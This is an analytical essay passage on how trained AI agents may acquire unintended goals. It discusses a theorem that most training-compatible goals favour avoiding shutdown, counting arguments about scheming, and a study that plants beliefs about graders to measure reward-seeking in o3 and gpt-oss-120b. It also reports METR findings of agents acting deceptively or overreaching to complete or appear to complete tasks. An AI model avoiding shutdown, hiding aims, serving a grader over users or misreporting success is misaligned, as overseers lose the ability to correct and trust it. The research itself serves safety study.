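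Suppose the agent trains in the original building and is then placed in an unfamiliar annex with an off switch and three rooms where it can stay. Its behaviour in training is equally consistent with any rewards in the annex, so shuffling those rewards gives another goal compatible with training, and the earlier swapping argument still applies. If a compatible goal favours the off switch, swapping the switch's reward with that of any of the three rooms gives another compatible goal that favours avoiding it. In general, with n such rooms, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is 75 percent for three rooms and 99 percent for 99 rooms.

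Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal, which they treat as a reward function.
- Every goal in the training-compatible set is equally likely.
- There are finitely many states and actions, and no reward is negative.
- The discount factor is high enough that returning to a room repeatedly is worth more than a single reward for shutting down.
- The agent can't get back to any state that it visited in training.

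Dropping the last assumption might sometimes strengthen the conclusion. If the annex had a door back to the building, an agent with a code for A would have a known reason to leave the switch alone.

The equal-likelihood assumption is much harder to defend. It treats rewards in unseen places as unrelated to rewards in familiar ones, so nothing learned in training would carry over. But an agent that learned to follow the green light would also follow it in the annex, and it would press the off switch if the light were above it.

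The theorem also requires the off state to be new to the agent. A designer who trains on many tasks can make "switch yourself off" one of them, which rules out goals that conflict with that request in training. Whether the agent would also accept shutdown from an unfamiliar switch again depends on how it generalises. The theorem shows that good behaviour in training doesn't guarantee that an agent will accept shutdown elsewhere, but the figure of three quarters isn't an estimate of how often real agents would refuse.

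### Counting goals or weighing them

The same disagreement appears in a wider debate about *scheming*, which is when an AI system hides its real aims during training to gain power later. In a report on scheming, the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith discusses the argument that a schemer could have any of a huge variety of goals, while a well-behaved system needs one of a few. According to this argument, if many more of the goals that fit the training belong to schemers, we should expect to get a schemer.

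Belrose and Pope (2024) reject this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They compare it with an argument that neural networks can't generalise at all. Suppose a network has learned to tell cats from dogs in a set of photographs and now sees ten new ones. There are 1,024 ways to label the ten, all consistent with the labels it has already learned, and only one is completely right. If each way were equally likely, the network would almost always make a mistake, yet good networks often get all ten right. Training is much more likely to produce some rules than others, so counting the rules that fit the training data is little help in predicting which one the network will learn.

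Defenders of the counting argument can reply that researchers got networks to generalise well by trying many designs and keeping those that did best on data held out of training. Researchers have no comparable test for what an agent will do when it gets a real chance to seize power, since they can't safely give it one. A more modest version of the argument doesn't treat all goals as equally likely. It holds only that scheming deserves some weight as a possibility if many kinds of goal would lead to it and nobody knows how training determines which one an agent gets.

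This modest version seems reasonable, though it doesn't support any particular probability. Counting goals can show that training doesn't determine which one the agent ends up with, but turning that count into a probability requires a weight for each goal.

*Simplicity priors* supply such weights by favouring goals with short descriptions. Suppose each extra bit in the description halves a goal's weight. If "the room with the light" takes 8 bits and "the room that the code names" takes 10, the agent is four times as likely to learn to follow the light as the code. But the lengths depend on which concepts the network already has. For a model that has read millions of instructions and replies, "follow the instruction" and "get a high score" may both be very short.

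An experiment that Kokotajlo discusses gives some support to both sides. Researchers trained a small network to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. The network learned to head for that corner, and to go to the cheese only once it had reached the corner. Countless strange rules, such as "Get the cheese if it is in the top right, otherwise avoid it", would have done equally well in training, but the network didn't learn any of them. Its inductive bias favoured something simple, which counts against treating all goals as equally likely. But the designers wanted something else, so the experiment also counts against relying on simplicity to produce the intended goal.

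Thorstad doubts that such results tell us much about more capable systems. He told the language model GPT-4o to suppose its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He argues that a model trained on text from nearly every field is unlikely to confuse collecting keys with opening chests, and that broader training narrows the range of possible mistakes.

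Broad training probably prevents many simple confusions. But Kokotajlo distinguishes understanding what people intend from adopting it as a goal, and a conversation mainly tests understanding. If graders reward thoughtful refusals, a model that pursues a high score will give the same answer as one that has adopted the intended goal.

For now, the best way to find the weights is to measure them. Brown and Young did this and found that an object's shape generally influenced their agents more than its colour. But their mazes had only a few shapes and colours, and nobody has a similar table of weights for "what the user wants" and "what the grader will like".

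### Whether an agent that takes instructions has a goal of its own

An agent with a task code might seem to have no goal of its own, because its target changes whenever the code does. This is plainly true of the lookup table, and it may also be true of an agent that plans afresh from a replaceable reward function.

Kokotajlo describes people whose goals depend somewhat on the setting. Someone who works for a company and volunteers with a group of activists may pursue each group's aims while among its members and hardly think about the other group. Such a person misses easy chances to help one group while with the other, chances that someone with a single overall aim would take.

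A similar test would work in the building. Suppose an agent on its way to A can unlock door B without losing any reward, which would help if the next request is for B. An agent that pursues only its current code has no reason to unlock the door. If it regularly does so, even though nobody asked and its training never rewarded it, it is pursuing a goal that lasts beyond the current request. An agent whose training adds up rewards over a series of requests does have a reason, because unlocking the door raises its return. Such an agent might also gain by steering its user towards easier requests.

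An agent might acquire a goal of its own in two main ways. In the first, something useful for every task becomes an aim in itself, as seems to have happened with the keys and chests. Kokotajlo suggests that curiosity, a drive to accumulate resources and an aversion to repetition could arise this way. Varied training makes this kind of goal more likely relative to others, because it removes goals that suit only a few tasks and keeps those that help with nearly all of them.

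The second possibility is that the agent comes to care about the score. Kokotajlo mainly argues that an agent aiming at anything else will sometimes score less than it could in training, and that training will adjust it each time. An agent that understands its situation will score best by trying to score highly.

He gives several replies to this argument. Such moments may be so rare that training ends before they have much effect. People learn from rewards in the brain, but most of them care about other things too. A competent safety team could also set traps that offer a high score for clearly forbidden behaviour. The reward doesn't constrain what an agent does in situations unlike its training, so inductive bias determines its behaviour there.

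Kokotajlo and two colleagues estimated how likely various goals were to feature prominently in an imagined AI system that can do the work of research engineers. Their estimates were 50, 5 and 20 percent for the pursuit of reward, and 50, 80 and 50 percent for correlates, including goals that are useful for almost anything. All three gave at least an 80 percent chance that the system would pursue different goals in different circumstances. These are guesses about a fictional system, but they show how much people who have thought hard about the same arguments can disagree.

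An agent with many tasks seems most likely to end up with a mixture of this kind. It could follow the code in nearly every situation and still have a settled tendency, such as collecting keys or watching the score, that appears only when the code leaves the choice open. Tests that always give a clear instruction and score it correctly would never reveal that tendency.

### Tests for score-seeking

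A test for score-seeking needs a case where the scorer and the instruction disagree, as in the third row of the table. It is hard to arrange this for a language model without changing the task itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a way to change what the model believes about the scorer instead:

1. Train the model further on artificial documents about what the grader rewards.
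2. Choose the documents so that this conflicts with what users or developers want. For example, if a user wants code with detailed comments, the documents might claim that the grader prefers code with none.
3. Give the model a task and record whose preference it follows.

The study applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning. They often sided with the grader over users or developers, both on coding tasks and on tasks that test alignment, and generally did so more as training went on. The training was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training, so we can't infer from the result how often the released model would do the same.

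The study also tested gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, before and after deliberately training it to exploit flaws in its scoring. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percent before this training and 86 percent after. This is good evidence that the method detects score-seeking when it is present. The 33 percent is harder to interpret, since a model may follow a grader's preferences to get a high score or because it takes them as a sign of what good work looks like.

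An agent can learn behaviour that raises its score without having a higher score as its goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the systems correct more often. Because the feedback rewarded persuasive answers, a system could have learned a persuasive style as a habit, without representing the evaluators or their scores.

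In a June report, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete the tasks or appear to complete them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. In August, METR (2026) reported on its investigation of agents that had attacked an outside company during a security evaluation. It found that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the scorer worked, not by stealing the answers.

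These findings fit an agent pursuing a score or apparent success better than one with a settled drive for power. But investigators who reconstruct motives afterwards can't change one belief at a time and observe the effect on behaviour, as researchers did in the tests on o3. The agent might also have had longer-term aims but no good opportunity to act on them.
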